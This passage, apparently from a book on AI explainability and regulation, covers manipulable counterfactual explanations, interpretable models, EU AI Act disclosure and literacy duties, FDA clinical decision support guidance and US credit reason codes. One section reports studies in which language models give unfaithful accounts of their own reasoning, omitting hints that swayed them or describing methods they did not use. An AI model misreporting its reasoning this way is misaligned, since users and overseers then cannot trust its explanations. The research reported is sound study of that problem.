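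Manipulation is even harder to detect because DiCE gives different explanations when it starts from different random numbers. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive facts changed fewer facts on average than the unrestricted ones. An auditor who judged explanations only by how few facts they changed would have preferred the manipulated set in those cases.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for instance by running a thousand applications twice and changing only the applicant's sex. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey of the field, supports this advice. It reports a 2022 proof that a company can make an unfair model look fair to an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations, even if the model's predictions are public.

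This is good advice for an authority, but Alice can't run the bank's model. It still matters which explanation she gets, because it may be what prompts her to complain. Explanation cards don't solve this, because the bank decides which counterfactual to put on the card. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing the method, settings and random numbers in advance, with regulators agreeing on a specification for each sector, such as banking. An authority could then check whether the bank followed the specification, but not whether it had tried several models and kept the one with the most convenient explanations.

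*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that these methods can't support real contestation, because they have no formal connection to the reasoning behind an output. That seems too strong for counterfactuals. Whether Alice would have got the loan as a man is a fact about the bank's model, and an expert could check it for a court without knowing how the model works inside.

### Using a model that people can read

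In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding most of these problems by using interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for people to follow. She argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary.

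Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two were about equally accurate on data from Broward County in Florida. A defendant can see that the short model treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it.

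COMPAS also shows how a model that imitates a black box can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to mimic COMPAS, found that race mattered in the imitation, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Her criticism applies less to counterfactuals and exact SHAP values, which are calculated from the original model's outputs.

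Another of her arguments does apply to them, which is that it's hard to combine a black box's estimate with information the model didn't use. Greta knew that Farid's most important customer hadn't renewed its contract, but she couldn't tell how much this should add to the black box's estimate of 14%. A readable points table would have shown her what the model had already counted, so she could judge the rest herself.

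Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate, the usual objection to them, when the data are tables of meaningful facts. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Her team improved the predictions much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. She has never come across a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box, but one researcher's experience, even if broad, doesn't prove that no such task exists.

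Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing effort to build, and that companies can earn more from a secret model than from three rules anyone can copy. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this in settings where people's interests conflict.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. The AI Act contains neither rule, and Hinns and colleagues point out that it doesn't restrict the type of model. An authority could check the milder rule by running both models on the same test data, which is much easier than finding out whether Karin understood a letter. A company might build a poor interpretable model for the comparison,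 but Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this.

Farid's bank uses data on income, debts and overdrafts, so it may be able to switch to a readable model without losing much accuracy. The supermarket chain would find this harder because its program processes free-text CVs. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, and the theorems and cards of Günther and colleagues cover only data in tables.

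## Chatbots and generated content: disclosure, staff literacy and answers that explain themselves

Lena keeps the books at a German furniture company. The company has given a customer a €45 gift basket, and she asks the company's chatbot whether the cost is tax-deductible. The chatbot answers no and explains that businesses can deduct gifts to a business partner only up to €35 per person per year. The answer is clear and comes with a reason, but the reason is out of date because Germany raised the limit to €50 in 2024.

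Lena's chatbot runs on a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It generated the reason for its "no" in the same way as the "no" itself, whereas SHAP and counterfactual programs examine a finished model from outside.

The only AI Act duties about understanding that apply to this exchange are in Article 50, on disclosure, and Article 4, on AI literacy. The high-risk duties don't apply because answering tax questions for staff isn't a use listed in Annex III. They would apply if the company used the same model to rank job applicants.

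### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Under Article 50(1), providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them to inform people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people need this information to make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust". The official guidance on the Act thus uses the researchers' term, but for one of the Act's simplest duties. The Commission attributes the aim of this duty to Recital 132, although that recital is about impersonation and deception.

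The guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission approved the text in a cover note dated 20 July, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), but said it would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

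The duty covers systems that can hold a two-way exchange with a person, whether by text, voice or physical action. It doesn't cover spam filters, translation tools, conventional out-of-office replies, or an email that an AI system drafted and a service employee properly reviewed and sent herself. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip or negotiating a price, must disclose that they are artificial and who they are acting for. If a provider can't predict who its agent will interact with, it has to build the agent to disclose this wherever the agent is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

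To leave out the notice, a provider must show that an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. It isn't enough that people know chatbots exist, because they may not recognise one on a shop's help page. The provider also can't rely on the exception if the audience includes children, elderly people or others to whom the AI is less obvious.

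Lena's chatbot may well qualify. One of the Commission's examples of an obvious case is an internal assistant for "properly trained staff" who are AI literate and know they are using AI. Another is a coding assistant available only to professional developers.

Where the duty applies, the provider can choose the form of the notice. A prominent banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system", a chatbot's opening greeting or a spoken announcement at the start of a call will usually be enough. A special tone isn't enough on its own. Neither is a clause in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, the word "assistant" or a general statement that a website's services use AI. The Commission also rejects "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), because it names a technology without making clear that the user isn't dealing with a person.

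People must receive the notice by the time the interaction begins. The Commission thinks one prominent notice is likely to be enough in most cases, but it expects periodic reminders in riskier ones, such as chatbots that give financial, legal or health advice. A tax chatbot for the general public might therefore have to repeat its notice. Any chatbot must also disclose that it is AI if someone asks or seems confused about it. But the Commission warns that people overlook messages they see too often, which it calls "banner blindness", so more notices won't always leave people better informed.

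### Marks for machines and labels for people

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it. They might use watermarks or metadata, which is information stored in a file alongside the content itself. They must also offer a means of detection that gives people a readable result. As far as technically feasible, the marks must survive ordinary changes to the content and deliberate attacks, and each provider's solution must work with those of others.

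Systems already on the market got an extension to 2 December 2026 only for marking and detection. An older chatbot that both talks to people and generates text therefore still had to identify itself as AI from August.

Corrected spelling, translations and source code don't need a mark, but AI-written summaries do. The Commission also exempts output that is strictly technical, that only a limited group of professionals will see, and that stays inside the organisation. Lena's answer fits the last two conditions better than the first, so the provider probably has to mark it. The mark is of little use to Lena, who knows where she got the answer, but it could help a colleague who later finds the text in a file.

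Deployers have other duties. Under Article 50(3), they must tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them, but they don't have to say why. Under Article 50(4), they must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble existing people, things, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" broadly enough to include an invented but plausible person, though not a dragon. Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without any tool when they first encounter the content. If they are likely to join a video halfway through, a label at the beginning isn't enough. The rule is more lenient for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, where the disclosure shouldn't spoil the work.

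Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council. They can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

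Because of this exemption, a reader who sees the label on public-interest text has reason to suspect that nobody checked the facts, although a cautious publisher may also label text that an editor has reviewed. Lena's answer gets no such label, because text that only the person who asked can see doesn't count as published.

On 10 June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for marking and labelling AI-generated content (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts wrote the code (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented, have assessed it as adequate, so companies that sign it can show compliance by following it. Companies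 that don't sign have to show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the code, and the European Commission says they may face more requests for information. The code doesn't cover the notice under Article 50(1), for which providers have only the guidelines.

Companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. An authority can check most of these duties directly, for example by opening the chatbot to see whether a notice appears, or by running the detection tool on a sample of output.

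### One notice, very different answers

Lena learns from the notice that a machine wrote the answer, but not whether the answer is right. When a chatbot can't reliably answer a question, it may say so or produce a guess that reads like any other answer.

Suppose Lena asks two chatbots the same 100 questions, and neither can answer any of them correctly. The first gives 60 wrong guesses and the second gives 5, and both reply "I don't know" to the rest. Both chatbots could still carry the same disclosure notice.

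A label might still help if it made people more careful with false statements in particular. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, with 4,976 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI system had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false", so the label made participants slightly more like Boris, the doctor who rejects good advice along with bad.

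In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for public policies. Some participants read that an AI system had written the text, some that a human expert had, and some read nothing about the author. The texts shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved or how accurate people thought the text was.

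Both experiments used texts that the researchers chose, so they are only indirect evidence about someone who asks a chatbot her own question. They do suggest that a label affects trust in either all labelled content or none of it. Lena needs a reason to doubt one particular answer, and the law does little to provide one.

| Rule | Does it apply to Lena's question? | What she gets from it |
|---|---|---|
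| Article 50(1), notice | Yes, unless the AI is obvious to trained staff | She knows she is using AI |
| Article 50(2), marking | Probably | Software can recognise the text as generated |
| Article 50(4), label on text | No, because nobody publishes the answer | Nothing |
| Articles 13 and 14, instructions and oversight | No, because this isn't a high-risk use | Nothing |
| Article 86 and the GDPR's right to an explanation | No, because nobody has made a decision about her | Nothing |
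| Article 4, AI literacy | Yes | Training, guidance or other support from her employer |

### Article 4 before and after the amendment

Article 4 is the only rule in the table that applies to Lena and concerns her ability to judge an answer. It covers AI systems of every risk class. It is also the only such rule for much ordinary office work, such as summarising reports, drafting letters or looking up rules.

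Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy as best they could. The amended article, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", but they must still consider what their staff already know, the context in which the system will be used, and the people it will be used on.

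The Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people deploy AI in an informed way and become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition includes affected persons, but Article 4 does not require companies to teach them.

The Commission had originally proposed going further, by making the duty voluntary for companies and passing the task to itself and the member states. The European Policy Centre's *AI literacy is not a luxury* (2026) criticised this proposal in March. The legislators kept the duty binding. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an "obligation of means", which requires effort rather than a particular result. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the AI Board must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

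Suppose Lena's employer shows its 80 office workers a 20-minute video about AI. In a quiz afterwards, 50 of them wrongly say the chatbot looks up every answer in the current tax code. Under the old wording, an authority could have argued that this level of literacy was insufficient and that the employer could have done more. Now the employer can reply that the video supported literacy and that it doesn't have to guarantee a level. The authority would have a better case if the video never mentioned the chatbot, because the employer would have ignored the context of use.

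A more useful course would show staff wrong answers from their own chatbot, including one with an outdated limit, and teach them to look up every figure that goes into a tax return. An authority could inspect the course materials and attendance records. To find out whether the course worked, someone would have to give staff a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many of each they accepted. Article 4 doesn't require such a test.

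The weaker duty also makes the exception for obvious AI harder to rely on. A provider may leave out the notice for an internal assistant if the staff are properly trained and AI literate, but their employer can comply with Article 4 even if some of them aren't. Since the provider has to demonstrate that the exception applies, it would be safer to show the notice anyway.

### What makes people believe an answer

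The law gives Lena little help, so she has to judge the answer by how it reads. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied how well people do this. Participants read answers and explanations by three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The study compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

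They looked at two gaps. Suppose a model is 90% confident in one answer and 50% confident in another, and is right about that often. A reader who rates both answers at 85% trusts the model too much on average, which is a calibration gap. Her ratings also fail to separate the more reliable answer from the less reliable one, as the model's confidence scores do, which is a discrimination gap. David, who knew exactly how often the X-ray program was right, had only the discrimination gap.

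With the models' normal explanations, participants overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the explanations were reworded to express low, medium or high confidence, matching the model's own. The three models are now old, but people's readiness to believe confident prose has probably changed less.

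In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked at other features of an answer. They first watched people think aloud while answering factual questions with a language model's help. Then they ran a controlled experiment with 308 participants, varying whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or with sources.

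Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when those answers came with sources or when the explanation contained inconsistent statements.

So Lena is more likely to accept the wrong "no" because it comes with a rule about €35. A link to the current tax code would help her if she opened it and the page contradicted the chatbot. An explanation that mentioned €35 in one sentence and €50 in the next would also make her suspicious. More coherent models will give readers fewer of these accidental warnings, but a provider could have the model answer the same question several times and show Lena where the answers disagree.

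How an AI system words its uncertainty also matters. In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with those answers less often and got more questions right, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

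Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to show how certain it is. If it did, an authority could check compliance without testing users. It could ask the chatbot 1,000 tax questions with known answers and sort the replies by how certain they sound. If 95% of the confident replies and 60% of the doubtful ones are right, the wording helps readers decide what to check. If 80% are right in both groups, it doesn't. The test wouldn't show whether Lena pays attention to the wording.

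### When a model explains its own answer

Lena can check the €35 rule in the tax code, and it makes no difference to her how the model arrived at it. But if a language model had given Jamal's job application its 31 points and written a reason, he would want to know what actually lowered his score. He couldn't look that up, because it depends on what happened inside the model.

A model's description of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum, while another calculated the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its reply described the method taught at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The model had probably learned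 that description from human texts about arithmetic.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like a record of how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude's unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than its faithful reasoning. If people find long explanations more convincing, they may trust the unfaithful ones more.

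The hints were artificial, and results look better on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. This kind of unfaithfulness occurred in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

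The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25% and 0.04%, are compatible, because a model can avoid obvious contradictions and still leave out something that influenced its answer. For Jamal, omission is the greater danger, because an employer's model is unlikely to contradict itself in a single letter but might well omit his foreign school.

Suppose the supermarket chain uses a general language model to score applications, and the model writes that Jamal scored low because he has never led a team. If the chain gives Jamal this explanation, he may send proof that he had five employees in his shop. But if his school lowered the score, that proof won't address the real reason. Where the GDPR's right applies, a reason that played no part in the score wouldn't meet the CJEU's "actually applied" standard, and it could hardly be a main element of the decision under Article 86.

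The chain should therefore treat the model's reason as a guess and test it. It could add the five employees to Jamal's application and score it again, then score it with a German school in place of the Syrian one. A language model may give the same text a different score each time, so the chain would have to run each version perhaps 50 times and compare the averages. If the employees make no difference and the German school raises the average from 31 to 52, the chain can't send Jamal the model's explanation. It also has a discrimination problem that it would not have found by reading that explanation.

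## Clinical software in the United States: a legal test of what doctors rely on

A doctor with a patient in the room usually has to judge a program's advice from what is on the screen. In the United States, whether the screen shows enough for her to do so can determine whether the program legally counts as a medical device.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software meant for diagnosis or treatment. Depending on the risk, a maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling a device. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including some decision-support software for health professionals, such as programs that warn of drug interactions. The exemption relies on doctors to act as the safeguard when they can check the software's advice themselves.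 The FDA still oversees software whose advice they have to take on trust.

### Four conditions

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the four statutory conditions, all of which software must meet to avoid regulation as a device. This document is the agency's current guidance and isn't binding.

- **Inputs it may not use.** It must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors. The X-ray program that Anna and David used fails this condition, however well it explains itself.
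- **Inputs it may use.** It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines. A single blood glucose result qualifies, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The FDA also treats a series of blood tests over 24 hours, used to estimate the size of a heart attack, as a pattern.
- **Recommendations to professionals.** It must support or advise a health professional. An app that calculates insulin doses for patients remains a device.
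- **Independent review.** The maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she isn't meant to "rely primarily" on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

Even software that meets all four can lose the exemption. The health secretary can issue an order, after public comment, if a function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

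### Automation bias in the 2022 guidance

The FDA published two drafts before it settled on an interpretation in September 2022. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reproduces that version, which the agency has since replaced. In it, the FDA warned that automation bias can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system didn't prompt her.

The FDA named two situations in which doctors are more likely to rely too heavily on software. A doctor who sees a single answer tends to accept it without considering other information, whereas a list gives her something to compare. A doctor who must act urgently has no time to look further. The agency concluded that software directs the doctor, rather than advising her, when it gives one specific answer or supports a time-critical decision. Such software therefore failed the condition on recommendations, as did a program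 that gave only a risk score.

According to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, objected that Congress had written nothing about time-critical decisions. The statute doesn't mention them, but urgency still matters to the condition on independent review, because nobody can review a recommendation without time to read it. Thompson's objection is stronger against the FDA's use of urgency to decide whether something is a recommendation at all.

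The agency also set no numerical cutoff for "time-critical." In the webinar transcript *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2022), a participant from Duke pointed out that a developer could train a program to predict further ahead, and asked how many hours or days ahead would be enough. An FDA official replied that there was no single cutoff because it depends on the condition and the setting.

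### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and a corrected one on 29 January. The law itself hadn't changed.

| Point | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still makes it a device, but the FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
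| A single risk score | Makes the software a device | Same leniency, where a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the conditions on recommendations and on independent review | Count only under independent review |
| Causes of automation bias | Single answers and urgency | Urgency only |
| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include its logic or methods |
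| Presentation | No advice on information overload | Most relevant information first, with more detail available |

Cancer software shows the practical effect. In the 2022 webinar, the FDA classified a program as a device if it used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy result to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug. The 2026 guidance adds an example of a program that uses the same kind of information to tell a doctor that her patient is in the group for which a drug is approved. That program is not a device as long as the doctor can review the basis for its output.

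Lawyers disagree about how much the revised guidance changes. The law firm Covington, in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain. Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. The change is large for a company whose program gives a single answer, because it may now be able to sell the program without FDA review.

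At a town hall in March, FDA officials explained the new leniency but not why the passage about single answers and automation bias was removed (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). If only one treatment is appropriate, a doctor who accepts it without looking further does no harm. The danger is that a program may wrongly present one option as the only one, so the doctor sees no alternative that might make her hesitate.

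### A dose for Noah

Maya runs a clinic for people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little leaves them at risk of a stroke and too much can cause bleeding, so she regularly measures their INR, which shows how slowly their blood clots. Her software suggests what to do with the dose. For Noah, the screen might read like this:

> Noah, 74, takes 35 mg a week. His target INR is 2.0 to 3.0. Today's result is 3.4, and the last two were 2.6 and 2.8. The options are to keep the dose or reduce it to 32.5 mg a week, with another test within two weeks in either case. Both follow the clinic's 2025 guideline for a single result up to 0.5 above target in a previously stable patient (open guideline). We tested this program on 6,200 adults at eight clinics. Few were over 85, and none had liver disease. Nobody has updated Noah's list of medicines for four months, and some antibiotics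 raise the INR.

This, along with a label that lists the intended users and patients and how to obtain each input, covers most of what the FDA recommends for independent review. Maya can see which inputs the program used and compare them with Noah's file. She can apply the guideline's logic to his results herself. She can also tell from the test data whether the program has worked well on patients like him, although the label should include more detail about the results.

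The last two sentences may help Maya most. The FDA wants the output to mention missing or unexpected data, and here the gap prompts her to ask Noah about new medicines. He says an urgent care centre gave him an antibiotic last week. The program's data didn't include it, so both options may be wrong.

If the screen showed only "32.5 mg a week", the program would give a specific treatment output. The leniency introduced in 2026 wouldn't apply, because keeping the current dose is also appropriate. The program would also be a device if it advised Noah directly, or if it told an emergency doctor how to treat him while he was bleeding. Under a separate policy that officials described in the 2022 webinar, the FDA doesn't enforce device rules for simple calculations that doctors routinely use.

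### When nobody can follow the model

If the company replaces the guideline with a neural network trained on 200,000 dosing records, Maya can no longer work through the rule herself, but that alone doesn't make the program a device. In 2022 an FDA official said that even deep neural networks can meet the conditions. In March 2026 another official said that software based on large language models can also meet them if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations.

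In one example from the FDA's guidance, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It gives a list, the decision isn't urgent, and the label identifies the users and patients. The program still counts as a device because doctors don't learn exactly which information it takes from the patient's record, don't get enough detail about the data behind the algorithm to judge whether the results apply to their own patients, and can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

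The maker of Maya's network could fix the first two problems with better documentation. It could address the third by adding a SHAP list of the inputs that contributed most to Noah's suggested dose. Günther and colleagues showed that such lists can mislead, and the FDA's guidance sets no standard for how faithful they must be.

Maya can reach the guideline's recommendation on her own, but she can't derive the network's 32.5 mg, even if she learns that the network did well on patients like Noah and that his latest INR mattered most. If she accepts the dose because of the network's good record, she is relying primarily on the network. On a strict reading of the statute, good documentation wouldn't change that. The FDA reads the statute less strictly and accepts a description of the general approach, the data and the test results, together with information about the patient.

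If the company can't make even that much review possible, the network is a device. The leniency for single answers doesn't apply, because it covers only software that meets all the other conditions. Maya may still be able to use the network, but the company must follow the device rules, which may mean giving the FDA evidence that the network is safe and effective before selling it.

The FDA is still working out what such evidence should look like for generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) that poses 26 questions and is not even draft guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Under the paper's approach, a device's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in principle (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*,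 2026). Organisations representing care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). If they are right, that is also a reason against relying on doctors to review similar software outside device regulation.

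### Watching people use a device

If software counts as a medical device, the FDA may want to know how people actually use it. Its 2016 guidance on human factors describes how manufacturers should test this when mistakes in using the device could cause serious harm.

The maker first identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. For the dosing network, these might include entering the INR, noticing a missing value and telling a weekly dose from a daily one. The maker then recruits at least 15 representative users from each distinct group, such as doctors and nurses if both will use the network. They use the final design without help under realistic conditions, perhaps with a phone ringing and a patient waiting.

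Observers record mistakes, near misses and difficulties, and afterwards ask participants what went wrong. Participants' opinions aren't enough to establish whether the design is safe. If a nurse calls the screen very clear but has just entered 35 mg as a daily dose, the maker still has to find out whether the screen contributed to the error and whether a different design would prevent it. There is no general pass mark, because a single error can reveal a serious defect.

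A test with 15 people is enough to find common problems but not to measure rare ones. If each user has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will make it. If each user has a 1% chance, that probability falls to 14%. A test of this size is therefore too small to show that doctors accept wrong doses only 2% of the time.

It can still reveal something about reliance if the maker includes the right task. The maker could give participants a case in which the network has overlooked an antibiotic and see who notices. The maker would also have to include cases in which the network is right, to identify people like Boris, who reject good advice. Otherwise, a participant who distrusted every suggestion would appear to oversee the network very well.

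In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published nonbinding joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, makers should consider who needs information, why, what it should contain, and where, when and how to provide it. Users should learn about a device's purpose, performance, risks and known gaps. They should also learn about its logic "when available", a qualification that allows for models nobody can fully explain.

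Makers should also tell users when an update changes how the device performs. The regulators recommend designing all this with the people who will use it. That fits well with human factors testing, which can show whether users notice a warning.

### Able to review, or actually reviewing

Suppose Anna joins Maya's clinic, clicks on the first option for every patient and never opens the guideline. The guideline-based program still falls outside device regulation, because its maker intended her to review the basis for its recommendations and gave her what she needed to do so. The statutory test depends on the reliance the maker intends, whereas in SCHUFA the CJEU considered how strongly lenders actually drew on a score.

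This is a serious weakness because the exemption treats the doctor as the safeguard, yet nobody has to check that she acts as one. Makers of exempt software may never have to watch anyone use it, even though device makers may have to watch 15 nurses use the screen. Experiments on overreliance suggest that Anna isn't unusual.

But a company needs to know which rules apply before it sells a program. If the rules depended on what doctors did, the same software could be a device in Anna's clinic and not in Maya's, and its status could change when a clinic hired new staff. The FDA can check in advance whether the screen lists the inputs, whether doctors can open the guideline and whether the label describes the test data. The FDA also doesn't have to take the maker's word for a product's intended use, because federal regulations let it infer that use from the product's design and the circumstances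 of its sale. A company that advertised "the right dose in five seconds, no reading required" would struggle to argue that it intended doctors to review the software's recommendations.

The test also doesn't measure calibrated trust. If the network chooses doses better than Maya does, her patients may be best off if she follows it every time, as Anna did with the X-ray program. The exemption doesn't cover software meant to be relied on in this way, even if the reliance would be justified. The law allows such reliance, but the software remains under the FDA's oversight.

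A usability test could help show whether doctors who are able to review a program's recommendations actually do so. The maker could give 20 doctors the dosing screen, include several patients with outdated lists of medicines, and count how many doctors ask about new ones. The FDA's guidance says that developers may need usability testing in some cases to evaluate whether their software meets the condition on independent review. When someone asked at the town hall in March 2026 what evidence would be suitable, the FDA had no specific recommendations but said it may request information on such testing if it doubts that a program qualifies.

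## Reasons for refusal and human review in United States and South Korean law

Congress has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. This requirement applies whether or not anyone can review a program's advice, unlike the FDA's exemption for clinical software. Newer laws in California, Colorado and South Korea also address the human reviewer. South Korea's has been in force since 22 January 2026. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the real beginning of the compliance era for automated decisions.

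| Law | What the person learns | What the reviewer must understand | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The principal reasons for a refusal | Nothing, because the law doesn't require a reviewer | Federal agencies, and applicants who sue |
| California's privacy rules | Before use, how the program will work. On request, how it processed her data and what came out | How to interpret and use the output, if the business wants to avoid the rules | The state's privacy agency and attorney general |
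| Colorado's 2026 law | Before use, that a program plays a part. After a refusal, what part it played and what her rights are | The output's intended use, limits, types of input and main factors | The attorney general alone |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | That a product uses high-impact AI, and an explanation of its results | The Act requires human supervision but sets no test of understanding | The science ministry |

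### Turning a score into reasons

Omar applies for a car loan, and the lender's scoring program turns him down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the lender must give him its reasons or tell him he can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to be "specific" and to give the "principal reason(s)", as quoted in WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*.

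Regulation B expressly rejects "you did not reach our minimum score" and "you did not meet our internal standards" as inadequate reasons. "Your card balances are high compared with their limits" is adequate, because Omar can check it against his bank statements.

Lenders turn a score into a sentence like that by using reason codes, short standard phrases that are each tied to one factor in the scoring model. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways of choosing them. Suppose Omar needed 200 points and got 145.

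| Factor | Omar's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 50 | 55 | 85 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 46 | 50 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 47 | 50 |
| Total | 145 | 203 | 245 |

One method compares Omar with applicants who scored at or just above the minimum. He falls furthest behind them on card balances (25 points) and length of credit history (21). The other method compares him with all applicants, and his biggest gaps are then late payments (35) and card balances (30). A lender that gives two reasons would list late payments first under the second method but leave them out under the first. Regulation B permits both methods, so Omar could be given either pair of reasons.

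He would not learn from either letter how much he has to improve. If he improved on both factors in the first letter to the level of applicants who barely passed, he would have 191 points and the lender would refuse him again. The commentary even allows a lender to write "length of credit history" without saying that it is too short. Eva's letter about her phone contract was far more useful because it showed the points and what the result would have been without the unpaid bill.

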